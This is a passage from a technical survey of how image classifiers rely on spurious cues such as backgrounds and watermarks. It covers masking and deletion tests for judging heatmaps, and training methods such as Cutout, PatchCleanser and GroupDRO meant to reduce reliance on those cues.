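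Networks trained and tested with a rectangle over the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the masked images contained useful information beyond these three facts. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on intact X-rays also did better when tested on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, so these networks did use what lay outside the lungs.

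Some of that evidence is medically sound. Effusion can be visible outside the lung mask, and cardiomegaly, another of the conditions, is an enlarged heart. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way. The comparison between the two masks is also not quite fair, because lungs cut out along their outline look very unlike an ordinary X-ray. The networks did much better when a rectangle left some of the surroundings visible, but this could be due to evidence near the lungs or to a less disruptive mask.

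The same method gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested on images without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 when it was removed with a precise mask and 0.44 when it was removed with a rectangle. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. The exact values are uncertain because the dataset had only 1,345 images, but the results show that networks do not always classify well from the rest of the image when the relevant part is missing.

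### Masking an eighth of the picture

These tests require someone to know where the object is. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead locates task and shortcut regions by comparing heatmaps from three networks. The first, the network under study, was trained on data in which a shortcut usually went with the label. The second learned the label from roughly balanced data, and the third learned to predict the shortcut itself. Shortcut regions are those where the first and third heatmaps agree more than the second can explain, and task regions are those where the first and second agree more than the third can explain.

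The researchers divided each picture into 256 cells and masked 32 of them. The table gives changes in percentage points, based on region maps averaged over groups of similar pictures. The "gap" is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and shortcut. If the shortcut regions cause the errors, masking them should narrow the gap.

| Dataset and shortcut | Network | Accuracy, task masked | Accuracy, random masked | Accuracy, shortcut masked | Gap, shortcut masked |
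|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | ResNet | −10.5 | −2.4 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| | ViT | −12.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 | +4.4 |
| CheXpert, sex | ResNet | −4.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −5.9 |
| | ViT | −11.3 | −6.5 | +1.1 | −7.3 |
| Waterbirds, background | ResNet | −26.5 | −8.7 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| | ViT | −18.5 | −2.6 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Camelyon17, hospital | ResNet | −6.2 | −5.9 | −4.1 | +9.7 |
| | ViT | −5.1 | −3.6 | −3.5 | +7.9 |
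| ISIC2019, source collection | ResNet | −2.5 | −3.6 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| | ViT | −1.3 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −3.7 |

Masking the task regions lowered accuracy more than random masking in nine of the ten rows. Masking the shortcut regions narrowed the gap in only three. It did not do so even on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut by design. Redundancy is a likely reason, since the 32 masked cells cover only an eighth of the picture and leave most of the background visible. In Camelyon17's tissue samples, staining across the whole picture may reveal the hospital, and masking a small part of the picture would not remove that cue.

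In Waterbirds, masking the task regions, which mostly cover the bird, widened ResNet's gap from 24 to 83 points. The network may have relied on the background once the bird was obscured, which would make it wrong whenever the two conflicted. But a network that answered "landbird" for every masked image would also have a large gap. Accuracy for each combination of bird and background would distinguish these explanations, because a network that relied on the background would fail on both conflicting combinations, while one that always answered "landbird" would fail on both combinations with waterbirds.

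Achara and colleagues warn that these tests "are not conclusive", because masks make the pictures unlike the training data and masking the input does not show where shortcut information travels inside the network. With a finer grid, random masking sometimes did more harm than masking the chosen regions, which they take as a sign that the masked pictures were too unlike the training data.

### Ruling out a default answer

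To test for a default answer, a tester can hide objects of other classes with the same kind of mask and compare:

P(network answers c, when an object of class c is hidden) − P(network answers c, when another object is hidden)

If the network predicts "waterbird" for every picture with a grey hole, both probabilities are 1 and their difference is zero. Such a default can explain why a single prediction stays the same after the object is removed, but not high accuracy on a balanced test. A network that always predicted the same class would score 11.1% on ImageNet-9, far below the 40.5% that Xiao and colleagues measured.

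*SpurLens* (2025) runs a similar test on models that answer questions about pictures. It drops the parts of the input that show an object, then compares how often a model still reports the object with and without a suspected cue in the scene. With the skis removed, Qwen2-VL reported skis 56.7 percentage points more often when goggles were present. With howler monkeys removed, the largest difference for Llama 3.2 was 2.7 points. The object is missing in both groups, so a general tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain the difference. But these are the largest differences among the cues *SpurLens* tried, so chance may have inflated some of them.

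### Ruling out the mask

Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which shows whether the masks reveal the label. Using a mask of the same size and position in every picture removes this clue. Comparing a rectangular mask with one that follows the object's outline helps show how much the outline adds. A ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on a larger set of intact photographs scored 34.0% when a black rectangle hid the object and 55.8% when the black area had the object's shape. Some of the difference may come from the extra background visible around a precise outline.

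The mask can also act as evidence without matching the object's outline. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) covered the objects in ImageNet photographs and applied each network's final classification step separately to every cell of its last internal grid. In 24.6% to 37.9% of the photographs, depending on the network, at least one background cell still gave the correct label, which is a lenient criterion. For some classes, convolutional networks gave the object's label in the background more often after it was covered. Covering an object should not add evidence for it, so the mask may have contributed.

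Painting a plausible background over the object avoids leaving a visible hole. *Corner Cases* (2025) did this with ImageNet photographs and found that networks could still predict classes such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball, but did badly on many dog breeds. A program that generates the filling may recreate part of the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* instead collected real, unedited photographs that show the suspected cue without the object. It reports that spurious cues heavily influenced all the networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection. These photographs contain no mask, so a mask's colour or outline cannot explain the result.

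### Shortcut or legitimate context?

Even with a perfect edit, hiding the object cannot show whether the classifier relies on a shortcut or on legitimate context, because it uses the background in both cases. Context can be very useful when the object is unclear. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on foregrounds misclassified.

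Networks also lose much of their accuracy when the context is removed. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of ten pretrained networks, then removed everything except the object from the images. The classifiers kept between 32% and 66% of their original accuracy. Part of the loss may come from the unnatural surroundings. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds, which helps to show whether a result depends on the choice of background.

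Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to interpret 75 X-rays with the various masks used to test the network, to find out whether a correct diagnosis was still possible for sound medical reasons. If an expert can make the diagnosis from what is left, the network's success is less suspicious. An expert's failure does not prove that the network is using a shortcut, because the network may detect real signs of disease that people miss. Testing on pictures from a new source helps tell such signs from a shortcut, because signs of disease should carry over better than traces of a particular hospital or scanner.

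For ordinary photographs, the tester can put a clearly visible object back into a misleading setting. "Train" is a reasonable guess for an empty railway track, but not when the picture clearly shows something else. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that railway tracks strongly led CLIP to predict trains even when the labelled object was unrelated. Similarly, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 was 73.8% accurate when the pasted object had a matching background, but 48.8% accurate when the background consistently came from one particular wrong class. For many of these pictures, the background caused the network to misclassify an object it could otherwise recognise.

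## Which deletion test should judge a heatmap?

People often judge what a classifier relies on by looking at a heatmap, but different methods can produce very different heatmaps for the same prediction. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that there is no perfect heatmap to compare them with. Researchers therefore grade heatmaps by deletion. Deleting a patch that the heatmap scores highly should lower the classifier's output. The grade depends heavily on whether they delete patches one at a time or together.

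### One patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues use a single-deletion score. They first fine-tune the network on photographs with one missing patch, so that it is used to the hole. For each photograph, they then take three steps:

1. They delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
2. They draw a heatmap of the intact photograph and add up its values within each patch.
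3. They rank the patches by drop and by heatmap sum, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The score is the average over all N photographs:

score = (1/N) Σ r( (A₁, …, A₁₆), (D({1}), …, D({16})) )

where A₁ is the heatmap's sum in patch 1, and r is the Spearman correlation. Suppose there are only four patches, with drops of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 and heatmap sums of 10, 30, 5 and 1. The heatmap has the top two patches in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8.

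### In heatmap order

Incremental deletion removes the highest-ranked feature, then the next one as well, and so on until little or nothing is left. The result is the average output along the way:

average = (1/n) Σ f(x without the k highest-ranked features), for k = 1 to n

If the tester deletes the most important features first, a good heatmap makes the output fall early, so the average output is low. The tester can also delete the least important features first, in which case a high average is good. A related test, insertion, adds the most important features first to a blank or blurred image. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that the insertion average is equivalent to the average from deleting the least important features first.

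Hesse and colleagues applied both kinds of test to 19 heatmap methods on ResNet-50. The table shows three of the methods, with their ranks in brackets. A higher score is better in every column, but the scales differ, so only the ranks can be compared across columns. Integrated Gradients turns a baseline image, here random noise, into the photograph in small steps and averages the gradients along the way.

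| Method | Single deletion, fine-tuned | Single deletion, not fine-tuned | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 (1st) | 0.261 (5th) | 0.198 (15th) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 (joint 2nd) | 0.342 (joint 1st) | 0.537 (joint 1st) |
| RISE | 0.131 (7th) | 0.192 (9th) | 0.48 (6th) |

Integrated Gradients ranks first of the 19 methods on one test and near the bottom on another. In the middle column, which shows single deletions without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM already beats Integrated Gradients, so the classifier's unfamiliarity with images that have holes explains part of the disagreement. Integrated Gradients then falls from 5th to 15th place when the test changes from single to incremental deletion. The number of missing patches may not be the only difference between those two tests, because the incremental test used 32 steps and so presumably removed smaller pieces.

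Another cause is that the heatmap describes the intact photograph, while most of the incremental test uses photographs with large parts missing. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the heatmap after every step, Integrated Gradients did much better. Negative scores, which mark evidence against the class, also mattered. Ignoring their minus signs halved the single-deletion score of Integrated Gradients, to 0.125, but raised its incremental score to 0.273.

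### Which heatmap should win?

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model that processes each feature independently, which the real network may not do. They argue that every useful explanation simplifies, because the only exact explanation is the network itself, which is too complex to understand. They add that there is "no single, correct answer as to how simple this approximation should be".

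This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of how well a heatmap predicts single drops, but it doesn't justify using the highest-scoring heatmap to infer what the model relies on. If the duck and the water are interchangeable, as in the max model, both single drops are zero, so marking both doesn't raise a heatmap's score. The result is worse if a third patch has a small effect of its own. Suppose the output is 4·max(a, b) + 0.1c, where a is the duck, b is the water and c is a patch of reeds. The table compares three heatmaps.

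| Heatmap | Scores for a, b, c | Single deletion (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marks both cues | 2, 2, 0.1 | −1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| marks only the duck | 4, 0, 0.1 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| marks only the reeds | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The heatmap that marks both cues, the duck and the water, gives the Shapley values, but it gets the worst possible single-deletion score. The heatmap that marks only the reeds gets a perfect score on that test, although the reeds supply 0.1 of an output of 4.1. Of these tests, only deleting the most important patches first gives a clearly better score for marking both cues. Deleting the least important patches first cannot reveal that a heatmap has left out the water, because the duck alone keeps the output high.

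Gevaert and colleagues describe Sensitivity-n, a test that deletes random groups S of n features and correlates the drop D(S) with the sum of the heatmap's scores in S. In the example with n = 2, the heatmap that marks both cues gets a correlation of 1, the one that marks only the duck gets 0.48, and the one that marks only the reeds gets −1. Single deletion ranks these heatmaps in the opposite order. Deleting pairs would not be enough if there were three interchangeable cues, so a tester should use several group sizes.

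Here too, there are too many possible groups to test them all. Gevaert and colleagues usually test 100 random groups, which is a tiny sample when the features are single pixels. They therefore also delete groups of larger image segments, which gave much less noisy results on large photographs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers for extremely large images, reports a correlation over randomly selected patches as well as incremental deletion and insertion.

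Incremental deletion can also fail when evidence is spread over the whole image. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tests heatmaps for a classifier of leaf diseases. Deleting the pixels ranked most important first gave average outputs of 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM, while deleting pixels in random order gave 0.225, so the heatmaps did worse than random deletion. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the picture, so that enough of its texture remains after the marked region is gone. Random deletion may also have scattered small holes across the leaf, which can disrupt a network more than one large hole.

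### Networks that suit single deletion

BagNet-33 scores 0.797 on the single-deletion test, far above the best result for the ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet-33 averages scores from small regions, so the drops from single deletions describe nearly all of its calculation. Its heatmap shows those same regional scores. The high test score therefore reflects the network's design as well as the heatmap's quality.

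Among the ResNets, the scores fell as the networks got deeper, from 18 to 152 layers. Hesse and colleagues conclude that heatmaps describe deeper networks less correctly. The scores could also have fallen because patches interact more in deeper networks. A heatmap that accounts for combinations would then differ from the single drops even if it described the network well. The deeper ResNets' smaller worst-patch losses would fit this explanation, since they could be a sign of more backup. Measuring the joint excess of pairs of patches at each depth would test this.

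### Birds with removable parts

Parts of an object are hard to remove cleanly from a photograph, so *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses a dataset of computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and a program can render the same scene without any of them. The body underneath stays intact, so removing a part leaves no grey hole. In half of the training images, parts may be missing, and the correct answer for these images is every species that matches the parts still visible.

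Their single-deletion score uses the five parts instead of 16 patches and rescales the correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. They also run two group tests. In the preservation check, they keep only the parts the heatmap marks as important and record how often the label stays the same. In the deletion check, they remove all of those parts and record how often the label changes.

| Network and heatmap | Single deletion | Preservation check | Deletion check |
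|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BagNet, its own heatmap | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The parts that Integrated Gradients marks as important are nearly always enough for ResNet-50 to keep its label, and removing them usually changes the label. But the heatmap's ranking of the parts is only weakly related to how much the network's score drops when each part is removed alone. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either heatmap methods can't rank parts reliably or a heatmap is too simple a description of the network.

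The dataset has plenty of redundancy, which could contribute to this. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, and the researchers chose 50 of them at random as species. For a typical species, the chance that another species has the same four remaining parts is about 14% if the tail is missing and 4% if the eyes are. An accurate network can therefore usually identify a bird with one part missing.

The group checks also have weaknesses. The researchers choose the threshold for an "important" part to balance the checks against a penalty for marking unimportant parts, which may make the results look better than they should. The penalty also depends on single deletion, because a part counts as unimportant if removing it alone lowers the logit by less than 5%. A heatmap can therefore be penalized for correctly marking a backup.

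### Searching for the best order

Incremental deletion depends only on the order of the features, not on their exact scores. Wang and Wang therefore search for the best order without starting from a heatmap. They prove that this problem is NP-hard and approximate the solution with simulated annealing. This method repeatedly swaps two patches in the order, keeps the swap if the result improves, and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. With 16 patches, the difference between the result and a limit calculated from all possible groups of patches was almost negligible.

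They then used 49 patches and scored each order as the total output when deleting the least important patches first minus the total when deleting the most important first. For ResNet-18, the searched orders scored between about 32 and 34, depending on what filled the deleted patches. The best of eight heatmap methods scored between 16 and 17, far below the best possible result.

The searched order isn't necessarily a better explanation, because a search over many combinations can find quirks in how a network handles damaged images, as Carter and colleagues showed with nearly blank pictures. Wang and Wang themselves ask whether the explanation that maximises a test is the one people want.

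Their analysis also helps explain when single and incremental deletion should agree. If each patch adds its own fixed amount to the output, deleting patches in order of the drop each causes alone gives the best incremental result. A heatmap that ranks patches in that order would get the best score on both tests. Two imperfect heatmaps could still rank differently on the two tests, because the Spearman correlation counts errors anywhere in the ranking, while the incremental average depends most on patches with large effects.

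For practical use, Wang and Wang recommend deleting patches rather than pixels. When they deleted the same share of an image at random, the predictions got worse faster with smaller pieces, which suggests that the holes themselves had a stronger effect. The choice of filling also mattered much less with larger patches. They prefer deleting the least important patches first, because judging a heatmap by how quickly it lowers the output may reward it for disrupting the image instead of finding evidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this order in one of its tests, removing up to 90% of the pixels.

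Deleting the least important patches first tests whether the marked evidence is sufficient. The drawback, as the example with the duck and the water shows, is that a heatmap can omit backup evidence without penalty. Wang and Wang's alternative, which combines both deletion orders, keeps some of the information about backup evidence.

### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test. The tester deletes the pixels that the heatmaps rank highest from every training and test picture, then trains a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the heatmaps are supposed to have found the important pixels. Retraining gets the network used to missing pixels, but it also lets the network learn to use any evidence in the pixels that remain.

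The paper notes that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained on CIFAR-10 kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels, selected by Integrated Gradients, had been deleted. A retrained network's accuracy does not show that the original network ignored the deleted pixels, so Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison.

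Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), describe a further problem they call the sign issue. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain, and these can lie on the object. A patch of feathers might raise the "waterbird" logit by 1 and the "landbird" logit by 2, which lowers the probability of "waterbird" and gives the patch a negative score. A retrained network can still use the feathers to recognise the bird.

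Cai and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels in tests on three small-scale datasets. The retrained networks were more accurate when any of three heatmap methods guided the deletion than when pixels were deleted at random, so all three methods were worse than chance by ROAR's standard. Deleting pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, avoids the sign issue but doesn't solve the problem of redundant pixels that the original network never used.

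One proposed alternative keeps the highest-ranked pixels and adjusts only the network's last layer, so the network is much less able to learn replacements for the deleted pixels. A matching test deletes the pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative. The heatmap's score is the gap between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had a gap of 21.5 for ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for the transformer Swin-T. A version that averages over noisy copies of the image reached about 30 for both networks.

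One possible explanation they give for the poor result on Swin-T is that interactions cancel out. For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)² outputs 0 when both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero. Deleting either one changes the output to 1, which shows that each input matters, but deleting both leaves the output at 0, so the group deletion misses their effect.

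Cai and colleagues support their test partly by showing that it ranks Integrated Gradients first on the small datasets, as they expected from theory. This is weak evidence that the test is correct, because it assumes the ranking that the test is supposed to establish. Keeping only the top pixels, like deleting the least important ones first, also fails to detect when a heatmap omits one of two interchangeable cues, since the other is enough to preserve the label.

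### Scores for groups

A heatmap with one number per patch cannot show that two patches are interchangeable, however good the deletion test is. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. It measures error by adding features to an empty input and comparing the actual change in the output with the sum of those features' scores. For some functions with interacting features, no set of individual scores makes the total error zero.

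The max model is a simple case. Let s be the score for the duck and t the score for the water. The real output is 4 with the duck alone, 4 with the water alone and 4 with both, so the total error is

|4 − s| + |4 − t| + |4 − s − t| ≥ (4 − s) + (4 − t) − (4 − s − t) = 4

No choice of s and t gives an error below 4. Adding a score for the pair reduces the error to zero, with 4 for the duck, 4 for the water and −4 for the two together.

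You et al. prove that a function made of m such terms needs at most m groups. But m can be very large. Ten interchangeable cues would need 1,023 terms when written this way, so a method that reports only a few groups will often have to simplify as well.

*H-Sets* (2026) looks for sets of interacting pixels in an image classifier and scores each set by its Harsanyi dividend, the part of the set's effect that its smaller subsets don't account for. The −4 for the duck and water is one such dividend. The method then merges the sets into a single heatmap, which is easier to read but no longer shows which pixels belong together. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives pairs of features separate scores for synergy and redundancy, so the two can't cancel out in a single number.

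Sum-of-Parts builds the groups into the classifier. For each picture, one trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the patches. An existing network with fixed parameters makes a prediction from each group alone. Another trained component gives each group a weight, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the group predictions. The group masks did not reveal the label by themselves, since a network trained only on them did no better than guessing.

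Weiqiu You and colleagues compared 15 methods on ImageNet photographs using incremental tests. Sum-of-Parts had the best scores for both deletion (0.109) and insertion (0.930). BagNet, which does so well on single deletions, had the third-worst deletion score (0.595). They point out that the deletion test favours models that use few features, whether or not the explanation is accurate. BagNet can draw on evidence from many regions, so its output may fall slowly even when its heatmap is right.

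The group-based classifier also misclassified 26.7% of the pictures, compared with 9.7% for the network it was built from. Its groups show exactly how it combines evidence from the patches, but the original network may combine the same patches differently.

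## Does training against deletion also cure reliance on spurious cues?

Training a network to withstand missing parts is different from training it to rely on the right parts. A network that withstands missing parts still labels a duck on a lake "waterbird" when part of the duck is hidden, but that label may depend on the lake rather than the duck. If the network relies only on the water, hiding the whole duck could leave the label unchanged.

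### Training with random holes

Researchers usually pursue the first aim by hiding random parts of the training pictures. Cutout (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) blanks out one square in each picture. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) fills a rectangle of varying size with random values. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) divides the picture into a grid and drops patches at random. Singh and Lee reason that a network that recognises dogs by their faces will have to learn legs and tails when the face is hidden.

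Training against deletion does help with occlusion. When Zhong and colleagues covered half the area of CIFAR-10 test images, the error rate was 56% after training with Random Erasing and 75% without it. The test holes resembled the training holes, so some of the gain probably came from adapting to holes, as with the one-patch fine-tuning by Hesse and colleagues.

But when the dog's face is missing, a lawn can help the network as much as the legs do. Suppose a bird fits inside one of 16 patches, a lake fills the other 15, and the lake matches the label in 95% of the training pictures. If every picture loses one random patch, a network that uses only the bird has to guess in one picture out of 16, so it is wrong about 3% of the time. A network that uses only the lake is wrong 5% of the time. The best strategy is to use the bird when it is visible and the lake, the spurious cue, as a backup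 when it isn't.

If training always removes the most damaging patch, the bird network can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The lake network is still wrong only 5% of the time, as long as removing any one patch of water doesn't change its prediction. Stricter training against deletion can therefore favour the shortcut when the object is small.

Li and colleagues tested Cutout on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object are shortcuts for the type of car. Cutout made almost no difference. When both shortcuts conflicted with the car, accuracy fell by 71.4 points with Cutout and by 69.2 with ordinary training. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area, reduced reliance on the second object but made reliance on the background much worse. The drop in accuracy from a conflicting background grew from 15.3 points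 to 45.0.

The results for the carton watermark in ImageNet were a little better. Adding the watermark to every test picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points after ordinary training and by 18.0 after Cutout. But the drop may be smaller because Cutout made the network better at recognising objects that the watermark partly covers. After Cutout, the watermark still raised accuracy on cartons by 32 points, compared with 40 after ordinary training.

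### A guarantee against one hostile patch

An attacker can do more harm with a patch than merely hide something. A small sticker with a carefully designed pattern can make a network give the wrong label even when the object is in full view. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends against this by deleting parts of the picture. It needs a set of masks large enough that, wherever the sticker is, at least one of them hides it completely. It then works as follows:

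1. Apply each mask in turn and record the network's label. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. If the label stays the same every time, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the network labels correctly before the attack under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. One mask hides the sticker, and the picture under that mask is the same as it was before the attack, so the network labels it correctly. If all the labels in the first round agree, they must therefore be correct.

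If the labels disagree and the correct one is in the minority, it passes step 2 because the sticker stays hidden whichever second mask is added. A wrong minority label fails step 2 because one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the correct label. So if the correct label is in the majority, step 3 returns it.

For a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224, 36 masks are enough if each is 64 pixels wide. The 36 single masks and their 630 pairs give 666 versions of each picture to check. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly in all 666 versions, so it is the result of a worst-case group deletion test that hides up to 16% of the picture. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% against stickers covering 2% of the picture, and an accuracy of 83.9% without an attack.

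Later work improved both the training and the speed. Random holes seldom produce the worst pair of masks, so Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, search for a harmful pair during training. They find the most damaging single mask, then the second mask that does the most damage alongside it. This greedy search can miss two masks that do harm only together. Training this way raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy against stickers covering 3% of the picture from 58.1% to 62.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation needed for so many runs by masking features inside the network instead of the picture.

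The guarantee limits how much a small area can affect the prediction, whatever that area contains. A network that uses only water passes all 666 checks on a duck in front of a large lake. It is just as consistent in assigning the label "waterbird" to a landbird in front of the same lake, and PatchCleanser returns that wrong label in step 1.

A small shortcut is different, because swapping it counts as a patch attack. If a fireplug fits inside the permitted area, replacing it with a cow cannot change the label of a certified picture. But if the duck in a certified picture fits inside that area, PatchCleanser will still label the picture "waterbird" after someone replaces the duck with a landbird, so for that picture the guarantee also rules out reliance on the core cue.

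### Telling the network where the object is

To favour the object over its surroundings, training needs some information about which is which. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use masks that mark the object in each training picture. Every ten training steps, they take the pictures that the network labels correctly with more than 75% confidence, divide each into 50 regions, and search for the regions S with the highest score:

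F(S) = p(label | only S visible) + 1 − p(label | S removed)

The score is higher for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Training lowers the top region's score if that region lies outside the object, and penalises regions chosen later if they lie outside the object and raise the score further.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose in all six combinations of network and dataset, and the top region of a heatmap fell on the object more often than before. Chen and colleagues warn that this overlap does not prove the networks rely less on the background. They did not test pictures whose backgrounds pointed to another class. Using the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds during training gave higher accuracy in three of the six comparisons.

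The penalty may also miss backup cues. The search stops once the chosen regions alone give 80% confidence. If either the duck or the water is enough by itself and the search picks the duck first, it stops before reaching the water.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Another approach is to identify spurious cues and remove them one at a time. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how this can go wrong even in a small linear model. The model has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. In the only training example, z₁, s₁ and s₂ are all 1, z₂ and z₃ are 0, and y is 2.

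Many combinations of weights fit this example. The model takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is also what gradient descent tends to find in linear models of this kind. With all the features available, z₁, s₁ and s₂ each get a weight of 2/3. If the researcher removes s₂ and trains again, z₁ and s₁ have to share the total of 2 between them, and each gets a weight of 1. In this example, the weight on s₁ is

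w₁ = (2 − w₂) / 2

so it rises from 2/3 to 1 when w₂ falls from 2/3 to zero. A change in s₁ alone now shifts the prediction by half as much again as before.

Whether this matters depends on the test data. Because s₁ contains −3z₂, the model's effective weight on z₂ is −2 before s₂ is removed and −3 afterward. The true weight is 2, so predictions get worse for examples that vary in z₂. The effective weight on z₃ moves from −2 to 0, which improves predictions for examples that vary in z₃. Removing s₂ has these opposite effects even though neither spurious feature contains anything that the core features lack.

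Khani and Liang looked for the same effect in small neural networks trained on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%, which suggests that the network relied more on earrings. The linear example is clearer evidence, because the effect here is small and the labels in their table contradict the text about which features each network used.

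### The same trade in deep networks

The trade-off is much larger on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues gave training methods the correct labels for the background, the second object or both. One method keeps only a balanced subset of the pictures, where the labelled shortcut no longer predicts the type of car. Another, GroupDRO, keeps all the pictures but gives more weight to the combinations of car type and shortcut with the highest loss. The first column of figures shows accuracy in per cent when shortcuts match as often as in training, and the other columns show the change in percentage points.

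| Training | Shortcut labels used | Usual mix | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced subset | background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset | object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced subset | both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| GroupDRO | background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
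| GroupDRO | object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Fixing one shortcut, whether the background or the object, at least doubled the loss from a conflict in the other. In the balanced subsets, part of this effect may come from having less data. Balancing one shortcut leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures, and balancing both leaves about 80, which probably explains the accuracy of 71.1%. GroupDRO uses every picture and shows the same trade-off, so a shortage of data can't be the whole cause.

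Methods that guess the shortcut labels have a related problem. After one pass through the training pictures, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the second object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A method called EIIL uses this partly trained network to find the pictures where a shortcut misleads it. With a network trained for one pass, EIIL cut the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 24.7. With a network trained for two passes, the background loss was 21.5 points and the object loss was 6.8.

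Li and colleagues also report this kind of trade-off on ImageNet, but some of the evidence is weak. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 percentage points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, works on both shortcuts at once. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds. A small classifier estimates which kind of edit a test picture most resembles, and this estimate determines how much weight each final layer gets. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual pictures, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are and how to edit them.

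### Why the worst case can still improve

Alavi offers an explanation that doesn't require the remaining shortcut to grow stronger. It uses the additive rule, in which conflicting shortcuts lower the margin. The trainer removes a shortcut by randomising it in every training picture, so it no longer predicts the label and its strength falls to zero. Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 3 and the second object 2.5. The table gives the margin for each kind of picture.

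| Picture | Neither randomised | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| both shortcuts match | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| background conflicts | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| object conflicts | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| both conflict | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

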